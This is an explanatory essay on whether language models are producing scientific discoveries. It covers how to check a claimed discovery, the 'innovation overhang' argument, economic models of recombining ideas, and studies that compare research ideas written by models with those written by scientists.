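# Are language models producing a wave of scientific discoveries, and why is it hard to tell?

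## The question and the four checks on a claim of discovery

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers train it on a large share of what people have written, including much of the scientific literature, so one model holds facts from more fields than any scientist could master. Since 2023, people have argued about whether such models add to that literature or only repeat it. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines a discovery as any advance in the state of public knowledge. The definition is deliberately broad and includes proofs, tested hypotheses, faster algorithms and newly found software flaws.

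In 2023, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put the question in what became its usual form to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly the whole corpus of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". A moderately intelligent person who knew that much, he said, would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a cure in that. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the main reason was a lack of skill. The models knew a lot, especially in biology, where knowing many things matters more than deriving a formula, but they were not yet quite good enough to combine what they knew. He said he didn't "really have an answer" to why such a large advantage in knowledge had not already made up for mediocre skill.

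Nobody else had much of an answer either. The economist Alex Tabarrok repeated the question in February 2025 in *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on Marginal Revolution. He had quipped in 2023 that the models had made such connections and people just hadn't asked for them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

In the same month Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents, made the stronger claim on the forum LessWrong that LLMs had never done anything important. He wrote that they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, quoted the passage and replied with a rumour about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. After searching the internet without success, the chemist asked an LLM, which gave a plausible causal explanation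 of the problem and suggested a modified setup that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had picked it up from a web page, but when he searched again, now with the details, he found nobody discussing it.

Demski drew only what he called weak conclusions: that the model had probably generalised from loosely related chemistry in its training data, and that the number of novel insights was therefore above zero. An experiment also gave him a reason to expect this. Researchers trained a model further on only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then state that the city was Paris. So a model can infer a fact that no single training document contains. Demski conceded, though, that the researchers already knew about Paris. Wyeth predicted that nobody would confirm the rumour or find a better case.

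By 2026 "precisely zero" was no longer tenable. In March Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison 2026). In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In August METR wrote that LLMs had shown they could make novel discoveries across many domains. People now dispute how often this happens, how much the results matter and who deserves the credit.

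### From predicting text to running a research loop

Part of the change since 2023 is in how developers train the models. A model trained only to predict text tends to stay close to what people have already written. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This can reward a solution nobody has written down before, as long as the program can verify its answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), said that models trained this way on mathematics and coding puzzles learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between strategies.

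*Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes models that share knowledge from models that create it. A knowledge-sharing model passes on what people already know, so examiners can test it with questions whose answers they have. A knowledge-creating model has to be tested on questions nobody has answered, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics, so judging it depends on having a good way to verify its answers.

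The other part of the change is the agent, an LLM that software runs in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter and a search engine, so that it can act, see the result and act again. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes the most autonomous arrangement in its scheme. A person provides an idea and a plan with goals, constraints and a list of approaches that have already failed. The agent works out the details, writes and runs the experiments, records and analyses the results, and keeps a report up to date. It may also spend too long on an unproductive approach. The person still has to verify that the result is correct and original, and decide whether it merits publication. These tasks take a fair amount of work, and much of what follows is about them.

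### Helped, led, or moved the field

People who argue about AI and discovery often slide between three different claims.

One claim is that a model helped. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, credited OpenAI's GPT-5 with help on a proof, after several rounds of exchange that he likened to working with a graduate student. Willison (2025) quoted his assessment that the model almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good, but could help someone who otherwise knew what they were doing get unstuck. Other help is more modest. From October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 of Erdős's problems into the "solved" column of a public list, and Scientific American reported that most of this help was an enhanced literature search.

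A second claim is that a model led the work, meaning that it supplied the main idea and most of the argument. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a possible example. Researchers asked Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, to calculate certain constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights, and it produced all the mathematics in the resulting paper without human intervention, although people chose the problem. People disagree about how much a model must do to count as leading. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (April 2026) found many joint discoveries but no generally accepted case of an AI making one on its own, outside narrow domains where a computer searches a space that people have defined in advance. That finding seems out of date after the Erdős result in May, but the result does little to settle what "on its own" should mean.

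The third claim is that a whole field moved faster. A wave of discovery is a lasting rise in the rate of useful discoveries across a field. A few striking examples do not establish a wave, and one can happen without them. If every mathematician worked a third faster with an LLM, the field would speed up even if nobody credited any result to the model. METR therefore looked for changes of slope in long records of discoveries and treated which ones had an AI label as secondary. It found a sharp acceleration in reported software vulnerabilities, a more likely but less clear one in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in the optimisation of algorithms.

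Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the next. For example, Knuth's problem refutes "precisely zero", but we can learn almost nothing from it about the pace of computer science.

### The four checks

Any claim of discovery raises four questions: is the result correct, is it new, what did the model contribute, and is it useful? Different questions need different people to answer them, and the effort required varies greatly from field to field.

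**Correctness** is easiest to check in computing. If a model proposes a faster program, anyone can run it against the old one, and an automatic evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions without human judgement, can do this thousands of times a day. A working attack is close to proof that a software flaw is real. But as *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) points out, generated code can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm.

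In mathematics, expert referees traditionally check proofs, but they are slow. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (2026) recounts how referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify the whole proof. Hales then turned to computers. Today mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Once a proof is in Lean, checking it takes almost no effort, but someone still has to confirm that the code states and proves what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge-led team examined OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean code and the written paper did not match, although the team's leader thought the code was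 probably a valid solution anyway.

Laboratory science has no automatic checker like Lean. Claims have to be tested by experiment, which takes bench time, materials and skilled people, and ideally a second experiment in another laboratory. A model can propose hypotheses far faster than anyone can test them. When agents also run the analysis and write the paper, an outsider may not be able to retrace the work at all. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines misattributed numbers in such papers, cites a survey of AI-scientist systems that found their developers seldom release the random seeds, traces and intermediate outputs a checker would need.

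**Novelty** is easy to check where a field keeps a table of records. Elsewhere, someone has to search the literature for an earlier result, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. When researchers ran Aletheia on 700 open problems, nine turned out to have solutions already, in obscure papers that the main databases had missed. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao, a mathematician who tracks AI contributions to Erdős's problems, cautions that many of the easier problems have stayed open for decades because nobody seriously tried them, so their age is a poor guide to their difficulty.

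Expert review helps less than one would hope. Asking experts to judge the novelty of a whole research proposal is expensive, and they often disagree about what counts as new, according to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026). That paper proposes splitting a proposal into separate claims and checking each against the published record. LLMs add the problem of contamination, where the answer, or a strong hint of it, may be in the training data, the prompt or the search results. An idea can be missing from every database a scientist thinks to search and still have been in a document the model trained on. *GPT-5 for AI-assisted discovery* notes that it is difficult to rule this out. Only the developer can search the training data, and even that search may miss a paraphrase in another field's vocabulary.

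**Contribution** is the division of credit between the model, the people who guided it and earlier work. The evidence is in the prompts, transcripts and discarded attempts, which are fairly easy to read for whoever holds them but unavailable to almost everyone else. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) at least sorts its cases by type, with separate chapters for rediscoveries of known results, deep literature search, work in tandem with people, and new results. A short prompt doesn't settle how much credit the model deserves. METR collected several announcements in which people without special expertise had simply asked a model for a discovery and got one, but warned that expertise can enter unnoticed through the choice of problem, the training and the verification of the answer.

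The discarded attempts matter because they show how many tries lie behind a reported success. When OpenAI published ten proofs in the summer of 2026, at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had spent the same money on without success. Still, whoever filters the attempts may not deserve all the credit. Commenters on Demski's question discussed a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, for which an LLM had suggested a conjecture and then found a cleaner proof of it than the human one. A sceptic objected that the humans had proved it first and that the paper's results might not have been new. The commenter who defended the model's share granted that the humans had picked the good proof out of many bad ones, but pointed out that mathematicians also discard most of their own half-baked ideas. The defender argued that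 if people credit the human with everything until a model can do the entire job alone, the eventual change will look far more sudden than it was. That seems right, and it is a good reason to describe who did which step instead of looking for a single author.

**Usefulness** takes longest to establish. It is again easiest to show in computing, where a faster program saves machine time as soon as someone installs it. A laboratory finding may need years of further work before it changes a treatment or a material. In mathematics, other mathematicians judge whether a result is useful. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) argues that chaining known facts into a correct new one is not very hard, but finding an interesting result is, and that what a community finds interesting depends partly on taste and fashion. One rough test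 is to ask how people would react if a student had done the work. The Erdős result of May 2026 does well on this test. The model used approaches that mathematicians already knew, but MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* (2026) judged that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

The models' success has made this last check harder. Twenty-five leading mathematicians argued in an open letter, covered by Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* (2026), that solving problems was only ever a proxy for understanding. The proxy worked well enough while solutions came slowly and from people who could explain them. A correct proof that no human has understood passes the check on correctness, but its usefulness remains an open question.

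### The chemist's fix

Demski's anecdote answers only some of the four checks. It does well on correctness, because the modified setup worked. But the evidence is one chemist's report of one synthesis, passed along by an unknown number of people. It also supports the fix better than the model's explanation of the fault, since the fix could have worked for a different reason.

The anecdote doesn't establish that the trick was new. The chemist searched twice and found nothing, but practical tricks of this sort are kept in laboratory notebooks, theses, supplementary files and technicians' memories, and a search engine reaches only some of these. The model may have generalised from related chemistry, as Demski supposed, or it may have absorbed the trick from a page the chemist never found. Either way, it would have given the same helpful answer. Without a transcript, we also can't tell how much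 of the diagnosis the chemist had included in his question, or how many useless suggestions came before the good one.

The fix was useful to him, but it could help others only if he told them, and nothing in the story suggests that he published it. By METR's definition, it was not yet a discovery, because public knowledge had not advanced. Counts of discoveries therefore don't show whether a thousand chemists have had the same success or whether 999 of them got a plausible suggestion that failed.

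## The innovation overhang hypothesis

Behind Patel's question to Amodei is an argument that people usually leave half-stated. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The published literature contains many facts that would make a useful discovery if someone combined them, and nobody has.
2. People miss these combinations mainly because nobody can read everything.
3. An LLM has read nearly everything.
4. So an LLM should be able to make many of the missing combinations, even if only the trivial ones, and research should speed up.

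The supposed stock of discoveries in step 1 is sometimes called an innovation overhang. The phrase has no settled source, and many people who make the argument don't use it. It means a supply that has built up because of an obstacle, in this case the limits of human reading, and that would be released quickly once the obstacle was gone.

The argument requires very little of the model, which is why the shortage of discoveries seemed so odd. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Goedecke rejects one quick explanation, that a system trained to predict text can only reshuffle what people have already written. He points out that people also build new ideas out of things they have read and experienced, so the same reasoning would rule out new human ideas. I think he is right, but his reply shows only that a model could combine existing ideas. It leaves open whether many combinations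 are worth making and whether a model would find them.

### Swanson's two links

The best evidence for step 1 is older than LLMs. In the 1980s Don Swanson, a physicist by training and a newcomer to biology, noticed that magnesium deficiency causes symptoms similar to those of migraine. Nobody had connected the papers on migraine with those on magnesium's effects in the body. Swanson proposed that magnesium supplements might relieve migraine. He called such links "undiscovered public knowledge", and this one is almost exactly the kind of discovery Patel had in mind. Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for searching research papers, tells this story in its essay *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025).

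Swanson's other well-known case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Some papers reported that patients had unusually thick blood and sticky platelets. Other papers, by different people, reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. In both cases, one set of papers linked A to B and a separate set linked B to C, which suggested that A might have something to do with C.

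Later trials gave both ideas partial support. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a double-blind trial of fish oil in 32 patients. Those with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, tolerated cold for longer before an attack, but those whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Two placebo-controlled trials of magnesium, both published in 1996, had conflicting results. Peikert and colleagues found that attacks fell by about 42% with magnesium and 16% with placebo. Pfaffenrath and colleagues, who used a different magnesium salt, found no advantage over placebo. Swanson's reading produced two hypotheses worth testing, but other researchers took years to find out roughly how far each one held.

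We can't tell from two cases how many more there are. Swanson thought there must be "innumerable pairs of logically related, mutually isolated literatures", since things in nature are connected whether or not the specialists who study them talk to each other. That's a good reason to expect many unnoticed links, but most of them could be useless.

Researchers soon automated Swanson's method, first by counting which terms appear together and later by building large graphs of genes, drugs and diseases. But Elicit judges that his field, literature-based discovery, remains mostly theoretical, and that its discoveries rarely lead to a clinical trial or an approved drug. The best recent example of one that did is baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. In early 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its graphs and other machine-learning methods to screen 378 candidate treatments for COVID-19,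 cut them to six within two days and settled on baricitinib. In trials, patients who took it recovered faster and fewer died, and US regulators authorised its emergency use that November.

Some evidence also comes from materials science. Researchers trained a system on abstracts published up to a certain year and asked it to rank materials that might turn heat into electricity. Other scientists reported some of its top candidates only in later years. The earlier literature therefore contained hints, which a system could find, of discoveries that people had not yet made. Elicit adds that successful predictions of the actual future, rather than of results already known when the test was run, have been lacking.

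This history counts against step 2. For decades, computers have been able to look for links across far more papers than any person could read. If reading had been the only obstacle, more of the overhang should have been found by now. The history isn't decisive, because the older methods were crude and few working scientists used them. They found pairs or chains of terms, and many of the pairs were as uninformative as "diabetes" and "blood sugar". An LLM can take in the details of a problem and propose a mechanism in ordinary language, which is a large improvement.

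The improvement will be hard to show with the field's traditional test, though. For more than thirty years, developers mostly checked whether a new method could find Swanson's links again. An LLM's training data very likely includes descriptions of those links, so finding the one between magnesium and migraine doesn't show that it can find new ones.

Step 3 also needs qualification. A model's training data leaves out what scientists know but never write down, what companies keep private, and some paywalled work. Some of what it does include is wrong, and a combination of findings is more likely to contain an error than a single finding. If seven in ten published findings held up, two findings would both hold up only about half the time, and three would all hold up about a third of the time.

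### More ideas than anyone can process

Economists studied how ideas combine long before LLMs existed, and judging by their models, step 2 is wrong about the obstacle. In 1998 Martin Weitzman described "recombinant growth", in which researchers pair existing ideas, spend money to find out whether each pair works, and add the successes to the stock of ideas available for pairing. His example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp before he found a filament that worked.

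The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the process with a numerical example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes 1% of all pairs are viable. The 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, and testing them yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untested pairs, which yield 61 more. Growth looks ordinary for several rounds, then speeds up sharply. The fifth round has 1.6 million pairs to investigate, and the sixth has 153 million. If each investigation costs $1 million, the entire 2020 US GDP of $21 trillion would pay for only 21 million of them.

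After that, progress depends on how many ideas people can afford to turn into something usable, not on how many are possible. Weitzman's model has an enormous overhang, but no shortage of suggestions. A machine would help if it made testing cheaper or picked better candidates, but one that only supplied more pairs would add to a backlog that people would never finish.

Charles Jones built a different model in 2021, in which combinations vary in quality and only the best one found so far matters. Suppose the quality of each combination is a random draw from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The chance that a draw exceeds some level z is e^(−z), so among K draws about K × e^(−z) will exceed it. The best draw is roughly the level at which that number falls to one, which is z = log K (the natural logarithm). If there are N ingredients, and each can be included or left out, there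 are K = 2^N possible combinations, so the best has a quality of about log(2^N), or 0.69 × N. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, but the quality of the best one grows only in proportion to it. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year, so does the quality of the best combination.

Good combinations get rarer very fast in this kind of model. The essay uses a normal distribution, whose upper tail is even thinner. At a quality of 0, half of all draws are improvements. At 1, it takes about six draws to find something better, and at 5, more than three million.

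Suppose an LLM let people examine a thousand times as many combinations. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the best result would improve by about 6.9 units, the same as from ten extra ingredients. How much that matters depends on how thoroughly people had already searched. If they had examined a billion combinations, their best result would be about 21, and the LLM would raise it by a third. If they had somehow examined all the recipes from 1,000 ingredients, it would be about 693, and the LLM would raise it by 1%.

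Jones assumes that people sort through every combination effortlessly and need resources only to develop the promising ones, so there is no overhang for a machine to release. That can't be literally true, since 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe. The essay makes the assumption a little more believable by quoting the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that useless combinations never reached an inventor's conscious mind. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl take a middle position, also described in the essay. In their model, researchers can sort combinations, but less and less well as the number grows. AI can help for a while by sorting more, and it can give people access to knowledge from elsewhere, but eventually there are too many combinations for any machine.

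### A loop that daydreams

Even if useful combinations exist and a model has read both halves, something has to make it connect them. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests that models lacked a process for doing this. A chatbot works on whatever the user asks about. It doesn't turn over unrelated facts in the background, as people do, and in ordinary use it doesn't learn from what it has just worked out.

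Gwern's remedy is a loop of four steps:

1. Software picks two concepts at random from a store of documents.
2. A generator, which is an LLM with a suitable prompt, looks for a connection that isn't obvious, such as a shared mechanism or a solution in one field to a problem in the other.
3. A critic, which is another call to an LLM, scores the result from 1 to 10 on novelty, coherence and usefulness.
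4. The software puts the good results back into the store, where later rounds can combine them with something else.

With the fourth step, the loop does not have to try every group of three or four concepts. If a useful group of three contains at least one pair that is interesting by itself, the loop can find that pair first and add the third concept later.

Most pairs yield nothing useful, and Gwern calls the expense of trying them a "daydreaming tax". Based on the human example, Gwern guesses that a system might need up to 20 times as much background thinking as ordinary work, and that a good one might cost a hundred times as much per task as the LLM alone. Few ordinary users would pay that for an occasional insight. Gwern thinks researchers might, and that AI developers might spend billions of dollars on it to produce private training data for their next models.

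The loop relies on ideas being easier to judge than to create. That holds for puns, which are Gwern's example, and for proofs in Lean, but it's much less clear for a claim about magnesium. None of the critic's three scores measures whether a hypothesis is true, and a false hypothesis can be novel, coherent and, if it were true, very useful. Gwern acknowledges part of the problem and wonders whether some outside authority should review ideas before the system stores them, because this kind of search tends to find ideas that the critic wrongly scores highly. Otherwise, errors would accumulate in the store, and later rounds would build on them.

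Cunningham observes that models trained on human judgement rarely outperform people. A critic trained on what people find promising would probably approve the same ideas they do, and it might reject a link between two subjects that nobody had thought to connect.

### What it would cost to try every pair

A worked example shows where the difficulty is. The numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured them.

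A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in 100 million is useful, there are 5,000 discoveries to be made, which would be a large overhang. At one cent each, an LLM could examine every pair for $5 billion, or $1 million per discovery. Many drugs and materials are worth more than that.

Even if the critic recognised every useful pair and wrongly passed only one useless pair in 10,000, which is far better than most human reviewers could do, it would still pass 50 million false leads along with the 5,000 real ones. Only one lead in 10,000 on the list would be real. If a first test cost $1,000, testing the whole list would cost $50 billion, ten times as much as making it.

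A filter that removed most pairs at the start would change this completely. Swanson's method is one such filter, since it keeps a pair A and C only when both have a known link to some B. Suppose a filter discards 99.9% of pairs with negligible effort, including half of the useful ones.

| | Every pair | Filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | 500 billion | 500 million |
| Useful links among them | 5,000 | 2,500 |
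| Cost of the search at one cent a pair | $5 billion | $5 million |
| False leads | 50 million | 50,000 |
| False leads per useful link | 10,000 | 20 |
| Search plus $1,000 tests, per discovery | about $11 million | about $23,000 |

A laboratory could cope with twenty false leads for each real one, so the argument depends heavily on whether such a filter can exist. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) represents every possible idea as a point on a landscape whose height is the idea's value. If the heights are random, knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next one, and AI can't help because progress depends entirely on testing. If the landscape has hidden structure, a system with data on many points can guess where the high ground is.

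Real fields surely have some structure, or expertise would be worthless. It is less clear whether enough of that structure shows in published text for a model to learn it. Exhaustive search also quickly becomes too expensive beyond pairs. A million facts make about 1.7 × 10^17 groups of three, and trying them all at a cent each would cost $1.7 quadrillion.

One of Goedecke's explanations also concerns testing. He suggested that big ideas might come from experiments in the physical world, which a model can't run by itself. His strongest objection to this was that models hadn't produced anything interesting in mathematics either, where nobody needs a laboratory. The mathematical results of 2026 have removed that objection. If anything, they support his suggestion, because models produced notable results in a subject where they can check ideas without a laboratory.

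### Breakthroughs that replace ideas

Everyone discussed so far agrees that new ideas come from combining old ones. Some sociologists think the most important ideas arise differently. On their displacement view, a breakthrough happens when someone finds what is wrong with the dominant idea on a topic and offers a better one that does the same job, as when Einstein's account of gravity replaced Newton's. Such a breakthrough takes close knowledge of one topic, and having read everything else is not much of an advantage.

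Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, tested the two views on 41 million papers published between 1965 and 2024. They gave each paper a score for atypicality, which is high if it cites pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together. They also gave it a score for disruption, which depends on later papers:

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

N_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j is the number that cite both, and N_k is the number that cite only the references. D is close to 1 when nearly all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 draft of the human genome, a major achievement that built on existing ideas, scores −0.005.

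Li and colleagues found that the two scores tended to move in opposite directions in every discipline, period and team size they looked at. If broad recombination produced breakthroughs, the scores should rise together, but the most disruptive papers tended to cite conventional combinations of journals. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, for example, had seven references, all to mainstream mathematics and logic. The pattern also held with a different measure of breadth, based on how far apart in meaning the fields of a paper's references are.

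They then looked at 3,382 papers that exist as both a preprint and a later journal article. Authors often added more unusual references in revision, and those papers tended to become less disruptive. This comparison should be the most persuasive part of the study because it holds the authors and the topic fixed, but the effect is tiny. The coefficient for the change in disruption per unit of atypicality is −0.0009. Adding references should also have some effect mechanically, because each one gives later papers another chance to fall into N_j or N_k, which lowers a positive score even if the idea in the paper hasn't changed. One paper that Li and colleagues describe grew from 18 references to 33 between versions.

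The disruption score tracks what scientists mean by a breakthrough. Twenty scientists nominated 190 papers as either disruptive or developmental, and the score separated the two groups fairly well. Li and colleagues also cite two studies with mixed evidence on unusual combinations of ideas. Uzzi and others studied 17.9 million papers and found that those with atypical combinations tended to attract more citations. Fontana and others studied 230,000 physics papers and found no strong link between unusual combinations and Nobel-winning research. These findings are compatible if combining distant ideas often produces useful papers but seldom revolutionary ones.

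For that reason, I don't think the displacement view refutes the overhang hypothesis. The hypothesis only requires useful discoveries, and magnesium for migraine would be useful without displacing any theory. The view does limit how much such discoveries could add up to. Li, Lin and Wu (2024) went further in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, arguing that simply adding AI to science would speed the decline in breakthroughs. Their 2025 paper makes the more careful claim that AI good at recombination may have difficulty breaking with established ideas unless developers train it for that purpose.

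### When AI does all the work

A theoretical model from 2026 reaches a more surprising conclusion, that a fully automated research system would stop combining distant ideas at all. In Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci's *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. A distant combination is worth more if it succeeds and is less likely to succeed. AI makes success more likely, and the firm's best choice of distance turns out to be proportional to the power of AI in research, which the model defines as

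λ = m^φ × α^κ × (1 − α)^(1 − κ)

Here m is the productivity of AI, α is the share of research tasks that AI performs, and φ and κ are constants between 0 and 1. As α rises from zero, λ rises until α equals κ, then falls. When AI does everything, 1 − α is zero, so λ and the distance are also zero. If κ were 0.6, for example, the best distance would peak when AI did 60% of the tasks. It would be about a quarter below that peak at 90% and more than two-thirds below it at 99%.

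The collapse follows from the last factor in the formula. Bazzichi and colleagues included it to represent two worries: that AI will favour topics with plenty of data, and that firms with similar AI tools will all get the same suggestions. Partial automation could well have these effects. But the formula assumes that nothing can replace the human contribution, however good the AI becomes, so it can't be evidence for that claim. One of the empirical studies they cite in support, on materials scientists, has also been disowned by its author's university.

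Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, makes different assumptions and finds a different pattern. The AI in his model can interpolate. For example, if researchers know how a drug acts at 10 and 50 milligrams, it can predict the effect at 30 but not at 100. The scientists in the model want their discoveries to be useful to people who will apply them using AI. If the AI is weak, they ignore it. If it is moderately capable, they may choose less ambitious projects so that the AI can fill the gap between their result and existing knowledge. Only a sufficiently advanced AI clearly leads them to more novel research. The two models don't directly contradict each other, because Gans varies how capable the AI is, while the collapse in *Bridging Distant Ideas* comes from the share of the work the AI does.

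### What each view predicts

If the overhang hypothesis is right in its simple form, discoveries should arrive in a burst soon after models become good enough to use what they have read. They should be most common where the literature is large and split among specialists, as in biomedicine, and many should look obvious afterwards. The burst might not last. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. Each new generation of models reaches a little higher, picks what is there and stops, so progress comes in one-time jumps instead of at a permanently faster rate. For the wave to last, new discoveries would have to provide material for further discoveries as quickly as models use it up.

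Weitzman's model predicts a large increase in plausible suggestions and a much smaller rise in discoveries, concentrated in fields where ideas are easy to test. METR's counts partly fit this prediction, since the acceleration is sharpest in software vulnerabilities. But algorithms are also easy to test, and their record shows no clear acceleration. Jones's model implies a modest one-off gain from wider search, and a lasting gain only if AI makes the stock of ingredients grow faster.

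On the displacement view, models should produce many correct and useful results that extend the leading ideas in a field, and few that make scientists abandon those ideas. Checking this will take years because the disruption score depends on future citations. The automation model predicts that teams of people and AI will combine more distant ideas than people alone or nearly autonomous systems will. Researchers could test this sooner by comparing what each group cites.

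What matters most in the pair-counting example is the share of a model's promising-looking ideas that turn out to be any good. This share is easier to estimate than any of these other quantities. Researchers can give the ideas to scientists and have them carry some out.

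## Scientists judge research ideas written by models

In the first large comparison of this kind, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, to write one project proposal each. An LLM agent wrote proposals on the same topics, and 79 researchers scored them all without knowing where each came from. The study compared only the proposals and did not carry out the projects.

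Every proposal had to be about prompting, meaning better ways to word or sequence requests to an LLM, because such projects need little equipment and a later study could carry them out. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each topic, it collected up to 120 papers, generated 4,000 short ideas with some of those papers in the prompt, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. An LLM then rewrote both the human and the AI proposals in a uniform style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling them apart.

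The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84. The gap remained when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, and when they compared only scores from the same reviewer. The model's ideas also seemed more exciting (5.19 against 4.55), though the evidence for this was weaker. They seemed slightly less feasible (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could easily be chance. Overall scores were similar, at 4.85 for the model's ideas and 4.68 for the researchers'. Si also picked the most promising of the model's ideas by hand to form a third group. These picks matched the model's own ranking in only 17 of 49 cases. They scored a little higher than the model's top-ranked ideas on every measure, with 5.34 overall.

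The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also hardly agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split them into halves and compared which ideas each half sorted into the top and bottom quarters. The halves agreed 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of full papers at two large conferences reached 66% and 72%. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement and novelty, and almost not at all with feasibility. The study therefore shows only that a model could write proposals that experts found more novel than those their colleagues wrote in ten days.

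### What a proposal hides

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from among them, with no indication of whether a person or the model had written it. They had three months, and they could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and handed in their code and a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Another 23 people started but dropped out, one because the idea was too vague to carry out and the rest for personal reasons.

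| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas carried out | Model ideas as proposals | Model ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell by between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas' scores held steady on every measure except the overall one. The difference between these changes is statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead, but their lead is not statistically significant if each project counts once. The study therefore shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but not whether the human ideas were better.

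Luck probably accounts for part of the fall in scores. As proposals, these 24 model ideas had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while all the agent's ideas had averaged about 5.5. Because the reviewers agreed so little, a group that scored above average by chance would have scored closer to the average on any second review. But this explains only about half a point of the nearly two-point drop.

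Most of the rest seems to come from reviewers seeing more in a finished project than in a proposal. A proposal has no results, so reviewers tend to score it on the assumption that the method works. One wrote that a model's idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Experiments later showed that one proposed method, Empathetic Cascading Networks, was hardly better than a basic prompt that asked for empathy. Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual metrics and high computing costs, which almost nobody had mentioned when reviewing the proposals.

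Some proposals had also promised work that was impractical to carry out. One model idea excited reviewers because native speakers of several languages would judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM as the judge instead, to save time and money, and the new reviewers counted that as a weakness. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the model's ideas and none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, scores for the model's ideas still fell more than scores for the human ideas.

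The reviews of the original proposals suggest why the human ideas held up. Reviewers found these ideas less surprising and closer to existing work, and one remarked that an idea was not groundbreaking "but it will probably work". Researchers who have seen many of their own projects fail may leave out ideas that sound good but work badly. An LLM learns mostly from papers, which seldom describe abandoned projects.

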